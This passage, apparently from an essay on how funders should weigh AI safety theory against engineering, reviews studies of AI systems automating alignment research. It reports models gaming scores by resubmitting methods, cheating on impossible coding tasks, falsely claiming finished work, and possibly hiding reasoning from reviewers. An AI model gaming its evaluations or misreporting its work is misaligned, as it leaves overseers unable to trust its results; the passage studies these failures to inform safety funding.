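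The two forecasts are about slightly different things. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could become dangerous well before it met that standard. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating recent progress. But the doubling time is based mostly on software tasks, whose answers are easy to check, and the trend could slow.

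A funder who finds both forecasts partly convincing would assign a substantial probability to each of the three dates. In the example, that makes theory and engineering almost equal, so the quality of each proposal should matter more than whether it is theory or engineering.

### Can AI do the research?

Companies have begun to test whether AI systems can do safety research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that Claude did better than human researchers on this problem.

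In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), set Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Five copies worked on each problem at once. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and shared the result with the others. They could repeat this process for up to 48 hours. The researchers did not allow Claude to make the small model imitate a stronger one, and they rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

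Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. On all ten problems, they also improved the score on a test Claude had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. Claude beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. It cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and improve their ideas, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of those attempts will have scored well by luck. The comparison is better evidence that Claude can try many methods cheaply than that it is a better researcher.

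In another test, a weaker model helped train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding ways to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its safety training. The resulting model scored 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes each generation of AI can help make the next one safe, but the test covered only the ten problems Sonnet had been working on, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive a lot of further training.

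Claude also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. The researchers found these cases partly by reading its reasoning, which may not work with a future model that is better at hiding what it is doing.

### Would automation carry over to theory?

The August study is encouraging for engineering but much weaker evidence about theory. Claude could improve because every attempt received a score, whereas a theorist trying to decide what "honest" should mean for an AI system has no score to improve. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that limit.

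Claude also relied heavily on published ideas. On flattery, 98% of its methods used versions of one published technique. Without its survey of earlier research, it closed about 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though the researchers tried this only once. Theory is most needed where there are few published ideas to build on.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts agree on what counts as a correct answer, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is crisp, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so AI may speed up this part of theory a great deal. Deciding whether the theorem matters is fuzzy. Suppose an AI proves that a system never lies, where lying means stating something that the system has labelled false. Even if the proof is correct, the system could still deceive people by not labelling its statements.

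Mistakes in fuzzy work would be hard to catch. If developers train an AI to do research that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that people miss. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be 10%.

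Current models give some reason to worry. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests that gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time that it had finished. People can check code fairly easily, but they would find it harder to check a new theory of what makes an AI system trustworthy.

Automation could therefore widen the gap between the two kinds of work. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research may fall behind AI development for a similar reason. The most serious failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so studying them may take much longer than checking a test score.

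Some funders may decide to wait until AI can do the theory more cheaply. If the price fell as far as it did in the August study, from $150 to $4 an hour, the same budget would buy nearly 40 times as many hours. This is a reasonable argument against paying people to do long calculations that AI will soon do in minutes, but funders would still need theorists to choose the questions and notice when an answer is wrong, and those skills take years to learn.

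Companies themselves are likely to pay for automated work on measurable failures, so public and charitable money would probably add more by paying people to define failures that have no test yet and to check whether the theorems AI proves apply to real systems. ARC is already hiring someone to automate as much of its own research as possible. Christiano says that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a good chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months, which is unusually soon for a theory.
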